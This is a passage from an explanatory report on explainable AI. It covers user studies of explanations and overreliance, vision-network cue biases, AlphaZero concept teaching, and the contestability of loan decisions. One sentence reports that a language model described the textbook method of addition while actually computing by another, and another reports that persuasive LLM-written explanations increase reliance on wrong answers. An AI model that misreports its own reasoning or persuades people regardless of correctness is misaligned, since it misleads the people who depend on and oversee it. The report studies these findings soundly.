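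In such a study, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy. For a yes/no decision, a person's accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = a\,p + (1-a)(1-q)$$

where $a$ is the share of the AI's recommendations that are right, $p$ is how often the person follows the right ones, and $q$ is how often she follows the wrong ones. Suppose $a$ is 0.87 and an explanation raises both $p$ and $q$ by 10 percentage points. Accuracy rises by 8.7 − 1.3 = 7.4 points, although the person has become no better at telling good advice from bad. Her overreliance, the tendency to follow the AI when it is wrong, has got worse.

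Bansal and colleagues therefore tested an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. One group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and other groups also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or sentences chosen by LIME or by a person. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

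On the beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate, the AI alone was 84% accurate, and together they reached 89%. With LIME's explanation of the AI's answer, they reached 88%. Across the three tasks, no type of explanation, even one written by a person, significantly improved on showing the AI's confidence.

On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there without help. The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with its uncertain recommendations less often, but their final accuracy did not rise significantly.

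People over-rely on AI partly because they take an explanation as a sign of competence. For the logic questions, the researchers had written a supporting argument for every answer, including the wrong ones, and a fluent argument for a wrong answer can sound much like one for the right answer. Language models can now write such arguments for anything. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations written by language models made people follow an AI's predictions more often without making their decisions more accurate on average. The explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide.

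### The pooled evidence

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference to either result.

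This comparison is indirect, because studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways, including the task. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, looked more directly at what explanations add to an AI's output, using data from 4,589 participants. The average gain was small, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies at higher risk of bias tended to report larger improvements, so even this small gain may be partly an artefact of weak studies.

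The people in these experiments may have had too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had collected. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, no practice, and no feedback about the right answers. Under those conditions, people cannot learn when the AI tends to be wrong, however good its explanations are.

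When people had both explanations and feedback, they and the AI together outperformed the better of the two working alone by 0.30 standard deviations; with explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. The 0.30 figure comes from only 24 results and could plausibly lie between −0.18 and 0.48. No study gave feedback to only some of its participants, so, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge, other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

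Feedback alone is also not enough to make explanations help. Bansal's participants learned after every question whether they had been right. With the AI's help, they beat both the AI and people working alone, but they did just as well without explanations.

### Feeling that one understands

People's opinion of an explanation is a poor guide to whether it helped. Bansal's team explained an AI's judgments of beer reviews using sentences chosen by a person, and added a counterargument when the AI was unsure. Of the participants who saw these explanations, 70% called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence, but the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

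Experts can make the same mistake. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use either SHAP or a tool that displays an interpretable model to examine a model that predicted people's incomes. They had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values carelessly. The model therefore predicted unusually high incomes for people aged 38.

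Only four of the 11 noticed this problem, and on average they found 2.5 of the six. Yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them scrambled explanations, which presented the least important features as the most important and vice versa. These participants rated the model as less reasonable than the others did, but they were no more likely to say that something seemed wrong, and they rated the model about as ready for use. One decided that the link a scrambled chart showed between marriage, race and income "makes actual sense". More experienced data scientists were less easily misled.

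Psychologists call this kind of overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People often believe they know how a zip works until someone asks them to describe it. A chart can create the same illusion, because people who find it easy to read may assume they understand the model behind it.

### Leaky explanations

People can also read an explanation correctly but draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) described how this happens in *Explanation Navigator*. They showed nine people without technical training three explanations of an AI's score for an applicant seeking a higher credit card limit: SHAP scores, a counterfactual, and a set of curves showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the rest stayed the same.

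The participants had to answer four questions from each explanation, though no single explanation could answer them all. They rarely realised that the information was missing, and usually filled the gap with a guess about how the explanation worked:

- Four of the nine used the SHAP scores to decide what would happen if a feature increased. One reasoned that features with negative scores must be too low and "we need to increase them". This is the inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unreliable for SHAP.
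- Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the ones that had mattered most.
- All nine judged a feature's importance by the slope or shape of its curve.

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software engineering. Every explanation hides details of how it works. This does no harm as long as people use the explanation only to learn what it was designed to show, but they need those details to judge whether it supports any other conclusion.

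Showing participants all three explanations together did not reliably help, although together the explanations answered every question. Participants tended to stick with the one they liked best. They took another explanation as confirmation if it seemed to agree with their conclusion, and sometimes ignored it if it seemed to disagree. Because of this confirmation bias, showing people several methods may not correct the errors of each. An ordinary chatbot that answered questions with a suitable explanation did not reliably correct participants' mistakes either, because it never told them why their first conclusion was unsupported.

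The team then tested a chatbot that did, with 316 people online. Participants studied examples, some with the chatbot's help, and then took a ten-question test without it. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often participants recognised these questions.

| What participants had while studying | SHAP scores | Curves |
|---|---|---|
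| Explanation only | 29% | 16% |
| Chatbot that pointed out the explanation's limits | 50% | 34% |
| Chatbot that also provided a suitable explanation | 66% | 61% |

People who had used the full chatbot also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they were not just answering "cannot tell" more often. For SHAP scores, they got 80% of those questions right, compared with 68% for people who had only the explanation. But they took the test straight after studying, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts.

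The groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found the explanations to understand. So a company that tested its explanations by asking customers whether they were clear would have missed the problem.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations sometimes reduce overreliance. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. If checking takes as much work as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking, and an explanation will change this only if it saves them enough work.

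In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with an AI's help. In hard mazes, people relied less on the AI's wrong answers when an explanation showed its route, because following a route takes much less effort than finding one. In easier mazes, the explanation made little difference, since people could check the answer without it. Explanations that took more effort to follow helped less. People also relied less on the AI's wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

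Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, two of Bansal's co-authors, go further in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that for most tasks no explanation makes the answer easy to verify.

This account fits many of the results. The apartment model's weights show how it arrived at a price, but not what a buyer would pay. Someone who sees the word "delicious" highlighted in a beer review still has to read to the end, where the reviewer may have changed his mind. Telling a loan officer that income raised an applicant's score does not let him check whether she will repay.

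A heat map can make an AI's output easier to check if it highlights something an expert can recognise. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Those who saw heat maps with the AI's output had a balanced accuracy of 83.8%, against 79.1% for those who saw the output alone. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of X-rays with lesions that a radiologist identifies and the share of healthy ones that she clears. Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the gain must have come from the healthy X-rays, of which radiologists cleared about 77% with heat maps and 68% without. A radiologist can look at the highlighted spot, see that there is no lesion, and overrule the AI.

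But effort cannot be the only obstacle. The clinicians in Jabbour's study could see at a glance that a heat map highlighted bone, but they also had to know what this implied about the model. An explanation that makes checking easier also helps little if the person cannot recognise the right answer after looking.

Most systems offer little help with checking. Afroogh and colleagues describe a review by Hoffman of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, selected from 165 articles because they actually generated explanations. It sorts explanations into seven categories:

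1. Surface features, such as highlighted words
2. Examples of the AI's successes
3. Examples of its failures
4. The AI's reasoning
5. A diagnosis of why it fails
6. Ways for the user to explore how the AI behaves
7. Interaction in which the explanation adapts to the user

Most of the systems offered only the simpler kinds or did not let the user interact with them. Examples of failures would be especially relevant to overreliance because they show people when to check the AI's answers. According to the review, adaptive interaction contributes most to understanding but is the rarest. Chatbots have since made interaction much easier to provide, but the experiments with credit card decisions show that a chatbot can answer people's questions without correcting their misunderstandings.

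### Paid participants and professionals

Many participants in these experiments were people who do short online tasks for money. They are reasonable stand-ins for the public, and Kaur's data scientists made some of the same errors, which suggests that professionals are also prone to the illusion of understanding. But someone who earns a flat $2.50 for estimating apartment prices has little reason to check a model carefully. Bansal's team paid bonuses that nobody could earn in full by copying the AI, and explanations still did not help, so pay is unlikely to be the whole reason.

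Professionals have more at stake and can compare an explanation with what they know. That may be why the radiologists benefited, but other medical studies have found little or no extra gain:

- *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. An AI raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding saliency maps brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant improvement.
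- In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an AI raised clinicians' balanced accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's reasoning produced no significant further gain, although, as the title says, they increased trust and confidence.

Explanations may well have small benefits that a study of 35 neurosurgeons cannot detect. But greater trust without greater accuracy is a poor result in medicine, because a clinician who trusts the AI more may be less likely to question it when it is wrong. The evidence is also uneven in quality, and the review of medical imaging rated only eight studies, about 16% of those it assessed, as having a low risk of bias.

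Experiments with professionals are artificial too. The clinicians in Jabbour's study read written cases instead of examining real patients, and half of the AI predictions they saw came from a biased model. In a hospital, a good AI would be wrong much less often. Doctors who use the same AI for months might learn where it tends to fail, or they might stop checking because it is nearly always right. Single-session experiments cannot show which is more likely.

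## What can an explanation do when the AI and people disagree?

A radiologist who agrees with an AI's diagnosis would usually do the same thing with or without an explanation. She needs one when they disagree, because she then has to decide whether to change her mind.

Suppose the AI reports a tumour on a chest X-ray that looks healthy to her. There are three possibilities:

- The AI is wrong. It may have responded to an old scar, or to a tag that one hospital puts on its X-rays.
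- The AI is right, for a reason she would accept once she saw it. There is a small shadow behind a rib, and she missed it.
- The AI is right because of a pattern that people have no word for, such as a faint regularity across the whole lung that even experts cannot see.

If a radiologist disagrees with the AI because she missed a shadow behind a rib, a heat map can show it to her in seconds. It is much harder for her to tell whether the AI has made a mistake or found a real pattern that nobody can see, because in either case the map may highlight tissue that looks normal to her.

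### When a convincing explanation is evidence

An explanation helps to settle a disagreement only if it tends to look different when the AI is right and when it is wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 70 of every 100 disagreements, and its explanation convinces the radiologist in 80% of those 70 cases. How much this helps her depends on how often she is also convinced when the AI is wrong:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
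|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers convince her 80% of the time** | | | |
| Convincing explanation | 56 | 24 | 70% |
| Unconvincing explanation | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| **Wrong answers convince her 40% of the time** | | | |
| Convincing explanation | 56 | 12 | 82% |
| Unconvincing explanation | 14 | 18 | 44% |

If wrong answers convince her as often as right ones, the explanation leaves her where she started, at 70%. If they convince her half as often, a convincing explanation raises the figure to about 82%. The general rule is

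$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{convincing})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{convincing})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{convincing}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

Only the last fraction depends on the explanation. A company that makes its explanations more persuasive, whether the answers are right or wrong, will please its users without giving them any more information.

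Paying attention to an uninformative explanation can do harm. Suppose the question has only two possible answers, so either she or the AI must be right, and she follows the AI only when its explanation convinces her. If wrong answers convince her 80% of the time, she is right in 62 of 100 disagreements, made up of 56 where the AI is right and convinces her and 6 where it is wrong and doesn't. She would be right in 70 if she always followed the AI. With a fairly informative explanation, where wrong answers convince her 40% of the time, she is right in 56 + 18 = 74, four more than if she always followed the AI.

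Even that gain disappears if the AI is much better than she is. If the AI is right in 90 of 100 disagreements, it is still right 75% of the time when its explanation fails to convince her, so she should follow it anyway. With shares of 80% and 40%, the explanation can improve her decisions only if the AI is right in more than a third but less than three quarters of their disagreements.

A faithful explanation is not necessarily informative in this sense. The highlighted tissue may have produced the network's answer whether or not it contains a tumour. A fluent argument is not enough either, since Bansal's team could write one for every wrong answer in a law school test. An explanation helps more if the person can compare it with something she knows, although clinicians mostly failed to do this with the heat maps of biased models. Developers could measure both shares by collecting disagreements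 where the right answer later became known, then asking people who have not seen that answer whether the explanation convinces them.

### Texture or shape

People can check a reason only if they can perceive it, and image networks often use different cues than people do. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another. One picture showed a cat with an elephant's skin. ResNet-50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%, and no kind of cat was among its top three answers.

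The team had people and networks sort 1,280 such pictures into 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

The networks had little need to learn shapes. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The team then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time.

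In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what this experiment measured. They point out that the texture filled the background as well as the object, which favoured texture, and that people answered by clicking on icons of outlines, which favoured shape. They instead removed one cue at a time. They cut each photograph into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shapes, and smoothed the surfaces to remove texture. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

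| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 | Shuffled, 6 by 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The finer grid breaks up small shapes, such as an eye or a door handle, which seem to matter far more to the basic ResNet-50 than texture does. CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, was almost as robust to the shuffling as people. Modern training sometimes includes alterations that resemble the shuffling, so the newer networks may have been partly prepared for the test. A network that stays as accurate as people may also still use different cues.

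Newer studies have not settled the matter. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture when it conflicts with shape, and that language guidance during training shifts them towards shape. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object that even people cannot recognise many of the pictures in the original test. The test's score is also a ratio, so a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores the same as one that recognises 80% and 20%.

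In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) used puzzles instead of the ratio. They generated 16 square pieces that form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another, so only the overall shape distinguishes the two. A network scored a point only if it named both animals. The best of 86 networks came close to human performance. But two vision transformers with nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 76% and 75%, scored 24% and 78% on the puzzles. A buyer who compared only their ImageNet accuracy would not know which one relied on something people could recognise.

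The cues a network uses also depend on the subject of its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks trained on medical images generally relied more on colour than those trained on everyday photographs, and networks trained on aerial images relied more on texture. Someone who has learned what to expect from one kind of network may therefore misjudge another.

### Patterns that people cannot see

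People can see texture, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks also use highly predictive patterns that people can't understand. Their evidence came from adversarial examples, which are pictures with barely visible changes that mislead a network.

In their experiment, the researchers might, for example, alter a photograph of a dog until a network labelled it "cat", then add it to a new training set with that label. The labels in this set looked wrong to people, yet a second network trained on it could classify unaltered photographs. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of cats. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a second finding, that removing such patterns from the training data made networks harder to fool but less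 accurate on ordinary photographs.

Researchers disagree about what these patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) rejects the idea that they are real features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples use such patterns while others exploit blind spots in a particular network. According to *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), some of the patterns are linked to things people recognise, which would make them easier to interpret than they look, and others are artefacts of the data set.

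This matters to someone deciding whether to follow the AI. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* asks whether people would use these patterns themselves if they could see them. They probably should if the pattern comes from the disease, but not if it comes from the scanner, because it will stop working when the hospital buys a new scanner. Good accuracy on data from the same scanner doesn't show which kind of pattern the AI is using.

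Deep networks can also detect things in medical images that doctors cannot see. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that ordinary deep networks could identify patients' self-reported race from X-rays. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99. Body mass index, breast density and the diseases the patients had did not account for their accuracy.

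A network that can detect race doesn't necessarily use it to diagnose patients. But if it did, a radiologist could hardly tell from a heat map, because she cannot see race in the highlighted area. To find out, the hospital would have to compare the network's errors across groups of patients.

### When a strange explanation is not a bad sign

The radiologist's best evidence against the AI is an explanation that makes no sense to her, but this evidence is weaker if the AI uses patterns that people cannot see. Suppose again that the AI is right in 70 of 100 disagreements, but in 20 of those 70 it relies on a pattern she cannot see, so its explanation never convinces her. In the other 50, the explanation convinces her 80% of the time. When the AI is wrong, its explanation convinces her 40% of the time.

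She is now unconvinced in 30 cases where the AI is right and 18 where it is wrong. So even when the explanation doesn't convince her, the AI is right 62.5% of the time. If she overrules it whenever she is unconvinced, she will be right in only 58 of 100 disagreements, compared with 70 if she always follows it.

She cannot learn from the explanations how many cases are like this. She would need a record of past disagreements that shows how often the AI was right when nobody understood why.

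### Where is not what

Heat maps are particularly bad at telling these situations apart, because they show where the evidence was but not what it was. A map for "elephant" on the cat with elephant skin would probably cover the body, so someone who saw only the map could easily conclude that the network had responded to the animal's shape.

A Grad-CAM map leaves out much of the information in the layer it summarizes. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells, or about 100,000 activations. Grad-CAM combines them into 49 numbers. If a feature map for wrinkled skin and one for large ears have the same weight, equal activations in either add the same amount to a cell, so the Grad-CAM map looks the same whichever feature is active.

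A bright patch over the lung could mean a scar the network mistook for a tumour, a tumour the radiologist missed, or a texture that nobody has named. The map shows the radiologist where to look, but that is enough only if she can then see the reason. Concept activation vectors can test for a particular cue, but only if somebody thinks of it first. Researchers can also study individual neurons, but they misread the cat-and-car neuron for years.

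### Finding ideas that people do not have

Experts can sometimes learn a pattern even if nobody can name it. The best evidence comes from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. Its network proposes moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although the network had not been trained on human games. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) then looked for concepts that people did not already have.

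They represented each concept as a direction in the activations of one layer, much like a concept activation vector. But nobody can collect examples of an idea that nobody knows, so they used AlphaZero's search to find them. For a given position, they compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with sequences that it considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction $v$, with few numbers other than zero, such that

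$$v\cdot z_t^{+}\;\ge\;v\cdot z_t^{-}\qquad\text{at every step } t$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ contains the layer's activations at step $t$ of the preferred sequence, and $z_t^{-}$ contains those for a rejected one. If the two products are 3.1 and 2.4 at one step, and 3.5 and 2.2 at the next, the preferred sequence has more of the concept at both steps. The concept may then be part of what makes the plan good. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

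Many such directions describe familiar ideas or fit only one position, so the team used three filters:

- They started from positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favoured ideas that it had learned late in training.
- They taught each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one. They wanted concepts whose examples taught it more than randomly chosen positions did. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
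- They checked whether they could rebuild the concept more accurately from patterns in AlphaZero's games than from patterns in games between people. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Of every 1,000 candidates that reached the second filter, only 17 or 18 would remain. The last filter is the only one that compares AlphaZero with people, and it does so indirectly. A concept may be rare in people's games even though grandmasters know it.

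### Teaching the grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part in the study. The acknowledgements of an earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), list them as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. They first looked for the best move in a set of puzzles, four for each concept. Then they studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, and afterward tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never told them which concept a puzzle illustrated.

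In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square for it. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, then retreated to e3 when Black attacked it by advancing a pawn to h6. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better off. If the pawn were still on h7, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster later called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before studying AlphaZero's moves, and two of four new ones afterwards.

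| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. For one concept, which involved giving up material to gain space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the first puzzles but rejected the right move in a later one because it seemed to let Black keep an extra pawn or piece. The earlier version of the study reports that players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another, which counted as a failure.

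The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but it is at least 0.3 when calculated from the gains and losses they report, with each concept counted as one observation. The improvement is still unlikely to be pure luck, but it is less certain than it would be with a standard error of 0.12.

The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for moves that seem unnatural. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think it less likely for players who already search for unusual ideas. The researchers ruled out general learning when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, by comparing the concepts with random positions, but they did not run that comparison with the grandmasters. The study is therefore better evidence that people can learn from AlphaZero than that they learned these particular concepts.

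### What the grandmasters gained

The 2023 version suggests why people had missed these ideas. Players learn rules of thumb, such as controlling the centre and getting the king to safety, which influence the plans they consider. They also choose moves that will trouble a human opponent or bring a quick, safe win. AlphaZero learned without such rules, and its training did not reward fast wins. On this account, AlphaZero's concepts are mostly known ideas in unfamiliar combinations, which may be why experts could learn them.

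The grandmasters did not get an explanation in the usual sense. In *Digging deeper with deep learning*, the philosopher Claus Beisbart says that people understand why something is so only if they have a broadly correct explanation, accept it with good reason, and can reason with it, for example about what would happen if things were slightly different. He argues that scientists who merely use a network's predictions typically lack this understanding, because they do not know whether the network contains an explanation.

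The grandmasters could apply what they had learned to new positions, so they had some of the ability that Beisbart describes. But teaching by example seems to have given them a skill more than a reason, because nobody could state the concept to them in full, and Schut and colleagues warn that their own descriptions may not capture it.

Chess also makes this kind of teaching unusually easy. AlphaZero is so strong that its moves are a good answer key, and the students were among the best players in the world. Radiologists could in principle study cases selected in a similar way, but someone would first have to confirm with biopsies or later scans that the AI's pattern was real. The training would also come too late to help a patient whose X-ray is already in dispute.

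### Checking first and explaining later

People can sometimes settle a question without any explanation of how the AI reached its answer. The Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, stated that a map made of polynomials can always be reversed if its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's Fable model, as Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* recounts. The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. Anyone comfortable with algebra can check this, and Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it with proof-checking software. An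 explanation came later, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), where the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the bare formula looks like "a massive miracle", then gave a construction that makes it less mysterious. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear ones, so it can be split into a linear and a quadratic polynomial in three ways, which correspond to three points that the map sends to the same place. Tao still lacked a fully satisfying geometric reason for one step. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula, but not the numbers in front of them.

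### Reasons that people can contest

A refused loan applicant cannot check the bank's decision in this way, because nobody will ever see whether she would have repaid the loan. She has to rely on what the bank tells her.

The AI investor Kai-Fu Lee argues in *AI 2041* (2021), written with the novelist Chen Qiufan, that a deep network's real reason is an equation far too complex for a person to follow. An explanation for people therefore has to be simplified, but that doesn't settle which details to keep. Suppose the network refused the applicant mainly because the bank's records show that she missed a payment in March. The bank could tell her that her credit history was inadequate, or that she missed a payment in March. Both reasons are short, but the second is much more useful to her, because she may have a receipt she can use to dispute the record.

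The same explanation can therefore be useless to one person and informative to another. A loan officer who sees only the bank's records cannot tell whether the missed payment was recorded correctly, but the applicant can, because she knows whether she paid.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that people should demand explanations. In a 2018 interview with *Wired*, he said it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted on them. He argued that people cannot explain how they do most things either, and make up a story if asked. He said regulators should instead test how well a system performs and whether it is biased. In 2020 he asked on Twitter whether people would want to ban an AI surgeon that cures 90% of patients but cannot explain how it works, if the alternative is a human surgeon who cures 80%.

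Good evidence supports part of this view. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers made up reasons for choosing their stockings, and Claude 3.5 Haiku described the textbook method of addition but used a different one. The X-ray results also support testing, since comparing errors between groups can reveal a bias that no radiologist could see in a heat map.

The surgeon is a persuasive example because the surgeon and the patient want the same thing and hospitals can measure cure rates. The applicant is in a different position. The bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it cannot tell directly from its records how many refusals were mistakes. Even if the bank knew that 95% of its refusals were right, one refused applicant in 20 would still have a justified complaint, and the figure would not help her show that her refusal was a mistake.

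Afroogh and colleagues share some of Hinton's doubts and want experts to verify an AI's outputs instead of explaining them afterwards. They distinguish trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on verified performance without any understanding of how the system works. Verified performance helps the surgeon's patient, who wants to know whether to rely on the AI, but not the applicant, who wants to challenge it. Afroogh and colleagues themselves say that explanations are supposed to let people contest incorrect decisions, which verified average performance cannot do.

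To serve that purpose, the reason must have affected the decision. Otherwise the applicant may use her appeal to disprove something that made no difference. The bank can test a simple reason by correcting the record for March and running the network again. If the network relied on a pattern that nobody can name, the bank cannot give her such a reason, and she has nothing to dispute. A patient may gladly accept an unexplained decision from a surgeon with a better cure rate, but a refused applicant has much less cause to accept one, and in some countries the law entitles her to specific reasons.

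## What do companies research, use and have to explain?

Much of the research on explanation happens inside companies. Moshkovitz and colleagues, for example, include staff of Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Bosch and eBay as well as university researchers. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, they argue that researchers in their own field keep inventing methods before settling what an explanation is for, and that people often produce explanations, look at them and then do nothing more.

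### What the research papers contain

Of 617 recent papers on explaining or interpreting models, all from three leading conferences, 77% proposed a new method. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% tested explanations on people.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, answered 20 yes/no questions about each paper. The researchers answered a sample of 25 questions and agreed with the model on 22. An error rate of about one in eight hardly matters for the figure of 77%, but it could greatly change a figure as small as 11%. The model also recorded only the claims made in each paper, so the 56% counted as testing faithfulness may include many weak tests. The 11% for user studies covers only machine-learning research. Researchers in human–computer interaction run such studies more often but mostly publish elsewhere.

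Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explanation research has no sign of progress comparable to the rising accuracy that guided people who built image classifiers. This is their reply to the suggestion that explanation could develop as deep learning did, with working methods first and theory much later. The conflicting results of sanity checks and deletion tests support their point about progress. They do not criticize research on a network's internal parts if its main aim is to understand networks, since that research doesn't promise to help a user decide anything.

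### What users say about the methods

The same team surveyed 34 people about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Attribution was the most common choice, at 70.6%, but the 24 people who used it named 16 different techniques. Respondents had mostly picked a method because it was easy to use or well documented (52.9%) or popular (47.1%). Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

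Of the respondents, 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and the same share had difficulty explaining the results to end users. Even so, 76.5% said the method had helped them at least moderately, and one person said it had not helped at all.

These answers are compatible if people use explanations as hints. A developer who sees a hospital tag highlighted on an X-ray can remove the tag and run the network again, so the heat map can be useful even if it is partly wrong. But the data scientists Kaur and colleagues studied also felt they understood charts they had misread. A survey of opinions can't distinguish real help from such false confidence, and people who liked the methods may have been more willing to answer.

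The survey is also a poor guide to industry. Only six of the 34 worked at companies, while 24 worked at universities.

For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about fifty people from about thirty organisations. They found that most explanations in use were for engineers who wanted to debug the models they had built, and that few reached the people affected by the models' decisions.

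In the 2026 survey, 61.8% of respondents (who could name several audiences) had intended their explanations for machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% for experts in other fields and 29.4% for non-experts. Engineers and researchers are still the largest audience, but the two studies questioned such different groups of people that their results can't show a trend.

It makes sense for explanations to serve engineers first, because engineers have the model and the data and can test an explanation and fix the fault it reveals. Customers usually have neither, so they need explanations that someone has already tested.

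### Toolkits

Large technology companies have made the standard methods easy to run. The table lists some of their toolkits and the main methods each has offered, according to the companies' documentation.

| Company | Toolkit | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | SageMaker Clarify | Kernel SHAP |
| Google | Vertex Explainable AI | Approximate Shapley values, integrated gradients |
| IBM | AI Explainability 360 | LIME, SHAP, example-based explanations, interpretable models |
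| Meta | Captum | Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, SHAP, concept activation vectors |
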